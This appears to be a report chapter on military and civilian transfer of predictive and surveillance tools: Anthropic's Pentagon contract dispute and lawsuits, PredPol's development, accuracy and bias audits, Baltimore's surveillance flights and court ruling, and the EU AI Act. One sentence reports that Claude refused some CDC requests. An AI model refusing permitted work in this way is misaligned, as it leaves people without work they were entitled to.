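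In "Predicting Enemies" (*Virginia Law Review*, 2018), the law professor Ashley Deeks argued that the armed forces would inevitably adopt the kinds of predictive tools used in civilian criminal justice. Military detention boards, much like parole boards, have to judge how dangerous a person will be if released. Predictive policing estimates where crime will happen, and the military similarly tries to predict where an enemy will attack. Deeks wanted the military to prepare by studying the disputes over these tools that civilian courts had already been through.

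Those disputes concerned biased data, secret formulas and the weight an official should give to a score. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, but not to treat it as decisive. Deeks warned that a military version would create a "double black box", a hard-to-explain algorithm used in operations that outsiders can barely see. Commanders might welcome the freedom that secrecy gives them, but she argued that detention and targeting attract intense scrutiny anyway, so the military would do better to decide in advance which laws and policies govern its algorithms, and to say so publicly.

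The comparison with parole is useful, but wartime data are much worse. Suppose an army holds 1,000 people, releases the 100 who seem safest, and later finds ten of them fighting again. The 10 per cent return rate covers only the people judged safest, so it is a poor guide to how the 900 still in custody would behave. Even among the 100, the true rate may be higher, because some who returned to fighting will have escaped notice. Parole boards face the same difficulty, but they can usually check police and court records to see what happened to the people they released.

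Deeks's article is good evidence that lawyers saw the civilian method as a model for the military. However, it is a forecast and a set of recommendations. It does not document an army using a civilian score to decide whether to hold or free anyone, so the move from civilian to military use remains undocumented for detention.

### Language models from the market to the Pentagon

Language models, which learn from large amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks, entered government from the commercial market. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), the reporter Sam Biddle says that capabilities once associated with the CIA or the National Security Agency are now for sale. A company can sell nearly the same system to an army, a health agency and a police force, so the order of the contracts may be weak evidence of who influenced whom.

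Claude, a model made by the US company Anthropic, is the best-documented example because its sale to the government led to a lawsuit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the sequence. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, from March 2025, and awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million that July. In August, Anthropic and the government's purchasing agency announced that they would offer Claude Gov to civilian departments, Congress and the courts.

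The August agreement moved a national security product into civilian government, but civilian agencies did not depend on the Pentagon for access. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was already using the ordinary commercial model in 2025, and had trouble because the model refused some of its requests. Enforcement agencies also had access, since the Department of Homeland Security later had to block its staff from Anthropic's tools. That access does not establish that immigration officers used Claude to choose whom to investigate or arrest.

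### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without human involvement. The surveillance limit existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce it through the software or see what the Pentagon asked the model to do.

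In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs and spies out of sensitive systems. He also told defence contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

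Anthropic argued that AI makes new kinds of monitoring possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". It also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It said Claude was not reliable enough for use in weapons. The company accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

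The Pentagon argued that a contractor should not impose restrictions beyond those in the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had suggested that officials call it in real time to request an exception. He also wrote that the company might disable or alter the model during a war. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in a statement carried by the radio station WFMD that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) also objects that commanders cannot be sure they can rely on a tool if its supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

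The evidence before the court appears to give little support to the fear of a remote shutdown. Anthropic cannot access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and officials test each new version themselves. The disagreement about authority is harder to resolve. If the law already protects Americans adequately, Anthropic's surveillance clause adds little and gives a private company an unelected say in defence policy. If the law is outdated, "all lawful uses" could permit monitoring that legislators never considered. A contract may then be one of the few available checks, though a fragile one, because the Pentagon can buy from a company that sets fewer restrictions.

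The President's order also extended a military dispute to civilian agencies. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the health department all withdrew Claude within days, although the disputed terms concerned the Pentagon. A military contract can help a tool spread through civilian government, but civilian agencies may also drop the tool if the contract breaks down.

Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The court accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but found no sound basis for treating Anthropic as a saboteur. It noted that, the day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Axios'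 *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. An appeal against an earlier ruling for Anthropic had been on hold since April, according to MLex's *US appeal of loss to Anthropic stayed by US Ninth Circuit* (2026), while the parallel case went ahead in Washington.

That second case, before the federal appeals court in Washington, concerned a separate designation under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. At the hearing in May, one judge saw no "evidence of maliciousness", Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. But the panel ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that the secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology, according to the Civil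 Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in November. If both decisions stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its sensitive purchases, but the wider ban across government is unlawful.

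## Crime forecasting and the PredPol software

PredPol forecast where burglaries and car crime were most likely to happen next, and marked small squares on a map for police to patrol. Academics in California developed it, and dozens of American police departments used it. The US military helped pay for the research, but the documents suggest that the researchers modelled burglary in Los Angeles first and then applied the method to Iraq. Critics often trace PredPol to the Iraq war instead. Truthout's *From Fallujah to the San Fernando Valley* says that software of this kind "actually originates in US military-funded research to track insurgents" and to predict civilian casualties.

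### Army money and Los Angeles burglaries

The early work at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had both civilian and military sponsors. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, gave the university $749,747 to model crime hot spots, places where offences cluster. The budget began in January 2006, and the researchers planned to test their models on data from the Los Angeles, San Diego and Long Beach police. In May 2006, according to Truthout, the mathematician Andrea Bertozzi and the anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham also obtained an Army Research Office grant whose title mentioned counterterrorism. Galstyan, Bertozzi and colleagues (2011) describe what is probably the same project. It aimed to combine data from many sensors and to follow an "unfolding terrorist plan" much as a radar operator follows a moving vehicle.

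The group's first crime models simulated burglars wandering over a grid and choosing targets. They reproduced hot spots, but to use them on a real city the researchers would have needed to know how individual burglars moved. According to Mackenzie's *Predictive Policing* (2012), George Mohler, a postdoctoral researcher, then heard from the statistician Rick Schoenberg about a method seismologists use to separate earthquakes from their aftershocks, and tried it on burglaries. Mohler, Short and colleagues submitted the resulting paper, *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime*, to a journal in September 2009. It acknowledges two grants from the National Science Foundation, two from the Army and one from the Air Force.

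Lewis, Mohler and colleagues then applied the method to about 4,200 violent events in four parts of Iraq between March 2003 and the end of 2007, in *Self-Exciting Point Process Models of Civilian Deaths in Iraq*. They had only military funding, but they wrote that they were drawing on concepts from the study of crime, and they cited the burglary paper as their model. They also had to alter the method, mainly by letting the underlying rate of violence vary over time, because it shifted with politics and troop numbers. The formula that police later used left out this change and assumed a constant underlying rate in each place. When the Iraq paper appeared in a journal in July 2012, police in Santa Cruz, California, had been using the crime software for a year.

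Truthout's best evidence is a 2009 report in which the UCLA researchers told the military about their work with the Los Angeles police. Truthout interprets the report as a plan to apply military algorithms in the city, but the passage it quotes mostly describes how the police work would give the Army new algorithms "for dealing with insurgents and terrorists abroad". The passage also says that the police work used models developed in the military programme, so some ideas may have moved in both directions. *Dynamic Models of Insurgent Activity* (Bertozzi, Brantingham and Mohler, 2014), the final report on a later Army grant, states more clearly that the project extended ideas "beyond domestic crime applications to problems abroad involving insurgents". Researchers have a reason to emphasise military benefits when they write to a military sponsor, but both reports are consistent with the order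 of the papers.

PredPol's grade on the evidence scale is therefore "same researchers or funding". Military money helped pay for the burglary model, and nobody can say whether the group would have developed it as quickly without that money. The published record contradicts the stronger claim that the software came from Iraq. Some critics' concerns do not depend on which study came first. Truthout describes slides from Brantingham's talk to an Air Force laboratory that showed armed Afghan men and, elsewhere, Latino youths in Los Angeles labelled "gang members". The slides suggest that he presented insurgency and gang crime to the military as related problems.

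Civilian money also paid for the move into police work. In 2010 the research arm of the Justice Department gave the Los Angeles police $3 million to develop methods that included crime prediction. Santa Cruz put Mohler's software into daily use in July 2011, and burglaries that month were 27 per cent lower than a year earlier. The city had no comparison group, so the fall may have had other causes. Mohler and Brantingham incorporated PredPol with a group of Santa Cruz businessmen in 2012. The first full application for PredPol's patent, *Event forecasting system*, dates from September of that year.

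### How one burglary raises the forecast

Some regions have more earthquakes than others, and any earthquake makes another nearby more likely for a while. Burglary behaves similarly. Some blocks attract burglars year after year, and a burglar who has succeeded at one house often returns to it or tries the neighbours. Statisticians call this kind of process self-exciting, because each event raises the chance of more. For one small square of a city, the expected number of burglaries a day at time t is:

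λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·exp(−ω(t − t_i))

The background rate, μ, is the number of burglaries a day that the square would have without aftershocks. The sum adds extra risk for each past burglary in the square, where t_i is the time it happened. θ is the average number of further burglaries that each burglary directly triggers. ω controls how fast the extra risk fades, and the average delay before a triggered burglary is 1 ÷ ω days.

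Suppose μ is 0.1, or one burglary every ten days, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.2. One burglary yesterday adds 0.3 × 0.2 × exp(−0.2), or about 0.049, so today's expected rate is about 0.149, roughly 50% higher than usual. A week after the burglary, the increase is about 0.015, and after a month it is almost zero. The effects of recent burglaries add up, so another one three days ago would bring today's rate to about 0.182.

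Police records don't show which burglaries are aftershocks, so the software must estimate this along with μ, θ and ω. It begins with guesses for the three numbers and uses them to calculate the probability that each burglary belonged to the background. In the example, a burglary today after one yesterday has a 67 per cent chance of being background (0.1 ÷ 0.149) and a 33 per cent chance of being an aftershock. The software then revises its guesses. The new θ, for instance, is the sum of the aftershock probabilities divided by the number of burglaries. It repeats the two steps until the numbers barely change.

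When Mohler and colleagues fitted a more flexible version of the model to 5,376 burglaries in the San Fernando Valley, only about 13 per cent were classed as aftershocks, most of them at the same house as the first burglary. In the four parts of Iraq that Lewis and colleagues studied, the share of aftershocks was between 37 and 50 per cent. A forecast for Los Angeles therefore depended mostly on where burglary had long been common. Mohler and colleagues then flagged the riskiest tenth of the area each day. The areas flagged using the model contained 660 of 2,627 burglaries, compared with 547 for a hot-spot map based only on recent crimes.

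### From rates to boxes on a patrol map

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes how the Los Angeles version worked. The police records system sent the date, time, type and address of new crime reports to a remote server every hour. At four each morning, the software re-estimated the model from the previous 365 days and calculated a rate for every 150-by-150-metre square. It ranked the squares and put the top 20 on a map for each shift. Commanders printed the map and handed it out at roll call. Officers were to visit the squares when they were not answering calls, and they chose what to do there.

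PredPol left officers a great deal of discretion. They could ignore a box it marked on the map, sit in it for an hour, or stop everyone who walked through it.

A square with no recent crime can rank above one where a burglary happened yesterday. In the example above, any square with a background rate of 0.15 or more would rank above the burgled one. The boxes therefore moved much less than the daily updates might suggest. In the city's Southwest Division, 97 per cent of the algorithm's boxes were in the same place the next day, and 62 per cent were still there after 30 days. The police analyst who chose boxes for comparison repeated only 27 per cent the next day and 3 per cent after 30 days.

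### The field trial in Los Angeles

The trial ran in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day a crime analyst and the algorithm separately chose their boxes, and a random draw determined which map officers received. The maps looked the same, and neither officers nor commanders knew there were two kinds. After discarding days when an analyst was absent, the researchers had 510 days to compare.

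The algorithm predicted where crimes would happen more accurately than the analyst did. To measure accuracy without the effect of patrols, the researchers used maps that officers had not received. In Southwest Division, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7 per cent of burglaries and car crimes and the analyst's contained 2.1 per cent, while random boxes would have contained about 1 per cent. Officers never saw the maps in two districts of Kent, in England. The algorithm's boxes contained 9.8 per cent of crimes in one district, compared with 6.8 per cent for the analyst's, and 6.8 per cent in the other, compared with 4.0 per cent.

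These gains are real, but the standard was low. In Southwest, 46 crimes occurred in the algorithm's 4,680 boxes, so about 99 boxes in 100 contained none. The analyst there also did no better than a simple map of the previous week's crimes. A harder test would have compared the algorithm with a simple count of crimes over the previous year, because the algorithm used a year of data. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of its advantage came from the earthquake mathematics and how much from using data from a longer period.

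The best-known result is that patrols guided by the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4 per cent. The researchers fitted a line relating each day's crime in a division to the minutes officers spent in the boxes. On algorithm days, each additional 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, compared with an estimated 58.2 if no officers had patrolled the boxes. The 7.4 per cent is therefore not an improvement over the analysts.

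On analyst days the relationship was about half as strong, and chance could explain it. The paper does not test the difference between the two results, so it does not show that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did. Based on the published figures, the difference is 0.5 crimes per 1,000 minutes, with a standard error of about 0.7, so chance could easily produce it. CrimeSolutions, a Justice Department guide to research on crime prevention, nevertheless describes the difference as statistically significant.

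Patrol time is a further difficulty because the random draw decided which map officers received, but not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers have less free time on days with many crimes, so more patrol time would coincide with less crime even if the patrols prevented nothing. Comparing total crime on algorithm days and analyst days avoids this problem. Foothill Division had 62 days of each kind, with 346 target crimes on algorithm days and 347 on analyst days. The advantage that the researchers estimated for the algorithm would have produced a difference of about 20 crimes, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation over so few days. The trial is therefore good evidence that the algorithm forecast crime better than the analysts did, but weak evidence that using it reduced crime.

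All seven authors also had some stake in the result. Mohler and Brantingham had founded PredPol, three others sat on its board of advisers, and the remaining two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police. The paper discloses these ties and its funding from the National Science Foundation, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force. It also projects savings of $17 million a year for Los Angeles, again compared with no patrols in the boxes.

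### When patrols produce the data

The main technical objection to crime forecasting is that the software learns from records the police help create. If officers find more crime wherever they spend more time, a forecast can send them back to the same streets, where they will again find more crime.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac examined this risk in 2016 by running PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. According to The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, the algorithm would have sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. Lum and Isaac then simulated officers recording extra crimes in the places the algorithm flagged, and found that the forecasts became even more concentrated on those places.

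Danielle Ensign and colleagues proved in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018) that such a loop can send nearly all patrols to one district even when another has almost as much crime. Suppose officers find a crime on 60 per cent of visits to district A and on 50 per cent of visits to district B. Patrols in proportion to crime would split about 55 to 45. But if the software learns only from crimes that officers find, and assigns patrols in proportion to those, A's small lead brings it more visits, officers find more crimes there, and eventually nearly all patrols go to A. Ensign and colleagues propose giving less weight to crimes that officers find in places they already visit often.

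PredPol's defenders can answer that victims report most burglaries and car thefts, whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues found that such reports weaken the loop but do not remove it. Property crime may even produce a loop in the opposite direction, because patrols that deter burglars reduce the reports that attracted the patrols. The objection is much stronger for drug offences, which police mostly discover themselves. PredPol told its customers not to forecast those, but The Markup found that some did. In Piscataway, New Jersey, the software made nearly 9,600 predictions of drug-related offences.

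### The Markup's audit of 38 jurisdictions

Neither simulation used forecasts that PredPol had sent to police. In 2021 The Markup published the first independent analysis of such forecasts, which Gizmodo had found on a storage site that the company had left open to anyone. The reporters included only American police forces with at least six months of data, and removed predictions from dates when a force wasn't using the software. This left 5.9 million predictions for 38 cities and counties between February 2018 and January 2021.

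The reporters matched the predictions to census areas of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. In 32 of the 38 places, the most heavily targeted areas had a larger Black or Latino share of residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In 28, the least targeted areas had a larger white share, and in 27, poorer households were more common in the most targeted areas. Across all areas, however, the typical correlations were weak, at 0.16 between predictions and the Black share of residents and −0.26 between predictions and the white share. About ten places did not fit the pattern, some because the software had selected shopping-centre car parks in affluent districts.

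At one public housing complex in Jacksonville, Texas, PredPol's software predicted 3,276 assaults in 614 days. Police made 31 arrests there in that time, four of them for assault or domestic violence. The company said the police department had set up too many shifts, which produced duplicate predictions.

Brian MacDonald, the company's chief executive, called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete". He said that the files for at least 20 departments included reports that PredPol had generated for internal tests after those departments had left, though The Markup's date restriction should have removed most of these. His main reply was that the software had no information about residents' race or income. If some areas received more boxes, he said, it was because residents there reported more crimes.

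The audit can't settle that point, because The Markup had no way to check how many of the predicted crimes took place. Comparing predictions with population shows who would experience the extra policing. The reporters would have had to compare predictions with victims' reports to find out whether an area received more attention than those reports justified. Even an accurate forecast can impose an unequal burden. A 2018 study led by one of PredPol's founders estimated that in Indianapolis the software would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as white residents. The researchers found a way to reduce the disparity, but it made the predictions somewhat less accurate. PredPol did not adopt this change, saying it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims, and did not send the study to its police customers.

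The forecasts' effect on policing is also uncertain. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest records, arrest rates in the predicted areas were about the same whether or not PredPol had forecast a crime that day. One reason may be that officers often ignored the forecasts. Police in Plainfield, New Jersey, recorded responding to less than 2 per cent of predictions, although they may not have logged every visit. If officers rarely visited the predicted areas, the software could not have prevented much crime or contributed much to a feedback loop.

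### Why police departments dropped it

The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in April 2020. The police chief, Michel Moore, blamed the pandemic's effect on the budget, though critics had argued, according to the Los Angeles Times, that the software led to heavier policing in minority neighbourhoods. The department had also struggled to show that officers used it consistently. The police commission's inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at most of the locations the software flagged and more than an hour at some. A separate Los Angeles programme that scored individual people had ended in 2019. In June 2020 Santa Cruz, the first city to use PredPol, became the first in the United States to ban predictive policing.

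Elsewhere, officials mostly complained that they learned little from the forecasts. Of the 13 agencies that replied to The Markup, 11 had stopped using PredPol. The police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, saw no need to pay for a system "to tell us what we already knew", for example that one shopping plaza had a shoplifting problem. Piscataway's chief called it "a useless tool". These complaints are unsurprising, since the model's boxes stayed largely in the same places from month to month. Only one agency, in Elgin, Illinois, expressed concern about the racial and economic disparities. The police in Decatur, Georgia, still liked the software and said it helped them use their patrols efficiently.

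PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. *Predpol*, a web history by Architecture of Surveillance that is critical of the company, says SoundThinking has since absorbed it. SoundThinking, best known for its ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, took on Geolitica's engineers and patents in 2023, and Geolitica closed at the end of that year. SoundThinking already had patrol-planning software called ResourceRouter, which grew out of HunchLab, a former rival of PredPol. The United States has no official national register of such software, so no one knows how many police departments still patrol by forecast in 2026.

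## Baltimore's surveillance plane and the law on reusing military tools

Persistent Surveillance Systems, an Ohio company, flew camera planes over Baltimore in 2016 and again in 2020. Its founder, Ross McNutt, a former Air Force engineer, had developed a way to find the people planting roadside bombs in Iraq. The planes photographed everyone outdoors so that analysts could work backward from a crime to find out who had been there, whereas PredPol's forecasts sent officers to places where a crime might happen next. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that police could not use such aerial records without a warrant.

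### Following a dot through time

A police helicopter usually watches one target closely. A wide-area imaging system photographs a whole district at once, in much less detail, and stores the images. In a war, analysts therefore don't need to know in advance where a bomb will go off. After it explodes, they can run the images backwards to see who stopped at that spot and where they came from, then forwards to see where they went.

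In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the Fourth Circuit appeals court described how the system worked in 2020. Each plane took one picture a second, covering about 32 square miles. The contract limited the resolution to one pixel per person or car, so each appeared as a blurred dot. The contract also restricted flights to daylight, though the technology required neither limit.

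Suppose someone is shot at a street corner at ten past two. An analyst opens the image for that moment, marks the dots that represent people near the corner and steps forward a second at a time. One of these people gets into a car. At 30 miles an hour the car moves about 13 metres between images, so the analyst has to judge which dot in the next image is the same car. When it passes a street camera or a licence-plate reader, the analyst can check the image taken there to learn what the car looks like or who owns it. The analyst can then trace the car's movements before the shooting. Reports could also cover the people the suspects later met and where those people went.

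Machines took, transmitted and stored the pictures, and the company's software could link them to the city's cameras, plate readers and gunshot detectors. People did most of the other work. Between 15 and 25 contractors worked in two shifts, seven days a week. They aimed to give detectives a first briefing within 18 hours and a fuller report within 72. The trial judge found that an analyst needed hours to reconstruct a couple of hours of one person's movements. The Baltimore system hardly qualifies as an automated decision practice because analysts and detectives chose whom to follow, although its recording was automatic and covered everyone.

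The military connection is well supported. The ACLU's *Police Secretly Put Large Part of Baltimore Under Constant Aerial Video Surveillance* (2016), a statement by the group, traces the technology to Defense Department work for Iraq. The Ploughshares Monitor's *Eyes in the sky* (2019) says the US Air Force was the first to use such imaging in Iraq. McNutt's career justifies the grade "same researchers or funding". The top grade would need evidence that Baltimore received the military's own product, but the city used a private company's camera system, Hawkeye.

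### Compton, Dayton and the undisclosed flights

The company ran its early trials without the knowledge of the people below. In 2012 the Los Angeles County sheriff's office approved nine days of flights over Compton, a majority-Black city, according to a summary of Bloomberg Businessweek's reporting by the news site Common Dreams. Residents and the mayor were angry when they learned of the flights a year later, after the sheriff's office had already declined to sign a contract because it doubted the image quality. McNutt improved the equipment and took it to Dayton, Ohio. Baltimore's police were the first to sign a contract.

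Those flights began in January 2016. Stanley (2016), an analyst at the ACLU, described a Cessna circling for up to ten hours at a time. Nobody had told the mayor or the city government, according to The Ploughshares Monitor. Two billionaires, John and Laura Arnold, paid for the project, so the police did not have to ask the city for money, a request that would have made the flights public. Bloomberg Businessweek revealed the flights that August, and the police ended the project after an outcry.

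The National Policing Institute (2017), a police research foundation that then had a different name, reviewed the 2016 flights. It concluded that the method could help solve more crimes and make investigations cheaper, but recommended a more rigorous evaluation. The local news site Baltimore Fishbowl reports that the foundation also denied that the programme had been secret, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that the mayor didn't know about it. There was very little evidence that the flights solved crimes. According to reporting published by the Pulitzer Center, the police kept such poor records that it is unclear whether the footage helped to close one of roughly 100 murder cases.

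### What the 2020 pilot achieved

The second attempt was public. Police commissioner Michael Harrison announced a six-month trial in December 2019, and the department presented it at one community meeting and, after the pandemic began, on Facebook. The city's Board of Estimates approved the contract on 1 April 2020. Arnold Ventures, the couple's philanthropic company, paid the $3.7 million for the trial and also funded outside evaluations, including an $80,000 civil liberties audit, according to 1619 Education. The evaluators were therefore independent of the police but not of the pilot's sponsor. Their findings were mixed, which suggests that the funding did not lead them to favour the pilot.

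Most of the crimes happened when no plane was flying. The police department's own *Aerial Investigation Research (AIR) Pilot Program Mid Term Review* counted 778 murders, shootings, armed robberies and carjackings in the first three months. Only 181 took place during flight hours, and 96 of those were within the area a plane was photographing. For murders alone, the figure up to 20 August was 17 out of 121, according to CBS News' *Baltimore Police Department Releases Preliminary Report On Aerial Surveillance Program*.

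At the halfway point, arrests had closed 21 per cent of cases with aerial evidence and 16 per cent of the others, according to the Daily Herald. Only 81 cases had aerial evidence, so the gap amounts to about four arrests and could easily be due to chance.

RAND's *Preliminary Findings from the Aerial Investigation Research Pilot* (2021) made a better comparison by excluding crimes that police had solved within a day. Police solve many crimes by arresting someone at the scene or soon afterwards, and aerial images add little to those cases. Among the remaining crimes, the clearance rate was 7 percentage points higher for cases with aerial evidence than for similar cases without it, a statistically significant difference. RAND estimated that the programme may have helped solve 11 additional serious crimes in six months. The programme cost $3.7 million, or about $335,000 for each of those crimes.

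The pilot's results may understate what a full programme could do, because it started with one plane instead of three and a second joined only after nearly two months. But RAND's comparison may also overstate the system's benefits. Planes flew by day, when there are more witnesses, and the crimes they recorded were not chosen at random. RAND warned that offenders might have moved their crimes to the night, and that work on aerial leads might have taken detectives away from other cases. It planned a citywide study to find out.

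Residents' views are even less certain. The University of Baltimore's *Schaefer Center Report Finds Signs of Local Support for City's Aerial Investigation Research Program* describes a survey of 844 people in the summer of 2020. The response rate was 5.2 per cent, and the researchers sampled more people in poor and high-crime neighbourhoods, so the result is weak evidence of what residents across the city thought.

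### From crime scenes to a suspect's mother

Officials had told the public that analysts would track people to and from crime scenes. After the flights began, the police department's lawyers approved "supplemental requests" that went further. The Policing Project (2020), a group at New York University that carried out the civil liberties audit, gave the appeals court several examples. In one case, analysts watched the home of a suspect's mother for two days and tracked the people who came and went. In another, they followed a vehicle over three days, recorded eleven places where it stopped, and noted the driver's dealings with other people.

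The police also kept far more pictures than they had promised. The commissioner had told the city that the company would delete unanalysed pictures after 45 days. But if detectives asked about a particular day and the planes had captured anything relevant, the company kept all of that day's pictures, from every neighbourhood, indefinitely. Detectives made so many requests that the company kept the pictures from most days.

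The Policing Project's *Civil Rights & Civil Liberties Audit of Baltimore's Aerial Investigation Research (AIR) Program* concludes that the police mostly followed their published rules, apart from these "significant deviations". It recommends that only elected representatives, ideally the city council, be allowed to authorise such a system. The deviations are an example of function creep. The Board of Estimates had approved a tool for tracing people from crime scenes, and within months lawyers and detectives had turned it into one that could also watch a house.

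### Why the full court ruled against the police

Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle, a Baltimore advocacy group, and two residents sued in April 2020. A federal judge refused to stop the flights, and a three-judge appeals panel agreed with him that November. The full Fourth Circuit then reheard the case and reversed the decision by a vote of 8 to 7 on 24 June 2021.

By that time the programme was over. The planes had stopped flying on 31 October 2020, a new mayor opposed them, and the city cancelled the contract in February 2021. The company had deleted all but 14.2 per cent of its 6.7 million images, and those it kept were connected with about 200 criminal cases. The majority held that the dispute was still live because the police could consult the remaining images.

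The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that following a car along public roads for one journey is not a search. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), however, it ruled that police had carried out a search when they obtained a suspect's past locations from his mobile phone company. A long record of someone's movements can reveal their religion, friendships or medical treatment in a way that no single journey does. The phone records also let police trace anyone's past movements, including those of people nobody suspected at the time.

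Baltimore argued that its pictures showed people only as anonymous dots and had a gap every night. Chief Judge Roger Gregory, writing for the majority, answered that analysts could still follow people from day to day because most people sleep at home. If a dot enters a house in the evening, a dot that leaves the next morning is probably someone who lives there. He cited a study of 1.5 million phone users in which four random points from each person's location history were enough to single out 95 per cent of them. Plate readers and street cameras would make identifying people even easier. The majority compared the system, with its 45 days of pictures, to attaching "an ankle monitor" to everyone in the city.

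The majority therefore concluded that police carry out a search when they access the data, and that doing so without a warrant is unconstitutional. It objected to a searchable record of everyone's movements, which the government had both created and consulted, rather than to any single photograph. Phone companies, by contrast, collect location records for their own business, and police ask for them later.

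### The dissent

Judge Harvie Wilkinson wrote the main dissent. All seven dissenting judges agreed that the court should have dismissed the appeal because the programme no longer existed, but only five, including Wilkinson, supported the part of his opinion that defended the programme as constitutional. In a separate opinion, Judge Paul Niemeyer called the decision "the most stunning example of judicial overreach" he had witnessed in 31 years on the court, according to the Maryland State Bar Association.

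Wilkinson thought the majority had rushed. The trial judge, with a few weeks and fewer than 100 pages of evidence, had found that the planes could track a person for twelve hours at most. An appeals court should normally accept such findings or send the case back for more evidence. This procedural point is strong, but more evidence would probably have hurt the city, because the audit described tracking over several days, which the city's lawyers had said was impossible. The majority said it did not rely on the audit.

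Wilkinson cited Supreme Court decisions that allowed police to look without a warrant into a private garden from 1,000 feet and a greenhouse from 400 feet. He considered dots on a public street much less intrusive. He also compared the planes to roadside checkpoints for drunk drivers, which the Supreme Court has allowed because they serve a serious need and do not single anyone out. Baltimore had 348 murders in 2019 and 335 in 2020, and police cleared only 32 per cent of homicides in 2019.

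The older cases concerned brief observation of one property, so they are of little help in judging a record that lasts for weeks. The checkpoint comparison fits people who happen to be near a shooting, but not visitors to a suspect's mother, because detectives had chosen her house.

Wilkinson's practical warning is harder to answer. A city that cannot fly planes may buy more security cameras, which *Carpenter* expressly did not restrict, and its residents may end up with less privacy. Chicago's police use at least 35,000 street cameras, many of which can zoom in on small objects. Wilkinson also thought that voters and officials should settle such questions, and in Baltimore they had done so before the court ruled.

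The decision binds federal courts in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas. It does not prohibit the flights, and police with a warrant may still be able to use the pictures.

### The European Union's boundary

The Fourth Circuit's reasoning depended on what the pictures could reveal about people, so McNutt's earlier work on Iraq made no difference to it. German courts have also demanded clearer limits on police data analysis, and Israeli courts on phone tracking during the pandemic. General laws on artificial intelligence distinguish military from civilian systems by their present use rather than their origin.

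The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a company (Article 2(3)). Under Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the Act applies if a police force or aid agency uses a military system for its own work, even temporarily, and the new user must make sure that the system complies. A company that markets one system for both military and police use must comply from the start. If an army adopts a police system, the Act does not cover the army's use of it. A recital cannot create duties by itself, but the word "exclusively" in Article 2(3) supports the same reading.

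This boundary has applied since 2 February 2025, together with the Act's outright bans, such as the one on predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile of them. Under the 2024 text, the main duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many police, border and benefits tools, were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for these uses, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Public authorities already using such systems when the duties begin have until August 2030 to comply.

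A European police force that took over an air force's automatic tracking software would therefore come under the Act. A force that hired a service like Baltimore's might not, because the Act covers software that infers its outputs from data, and the Baltimore analysts did most of the inferring themselves. The Act also doesn't cover records, trained staff or working methods that an army passes on without an AI system. Other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules for police, have to deal with those transfers.

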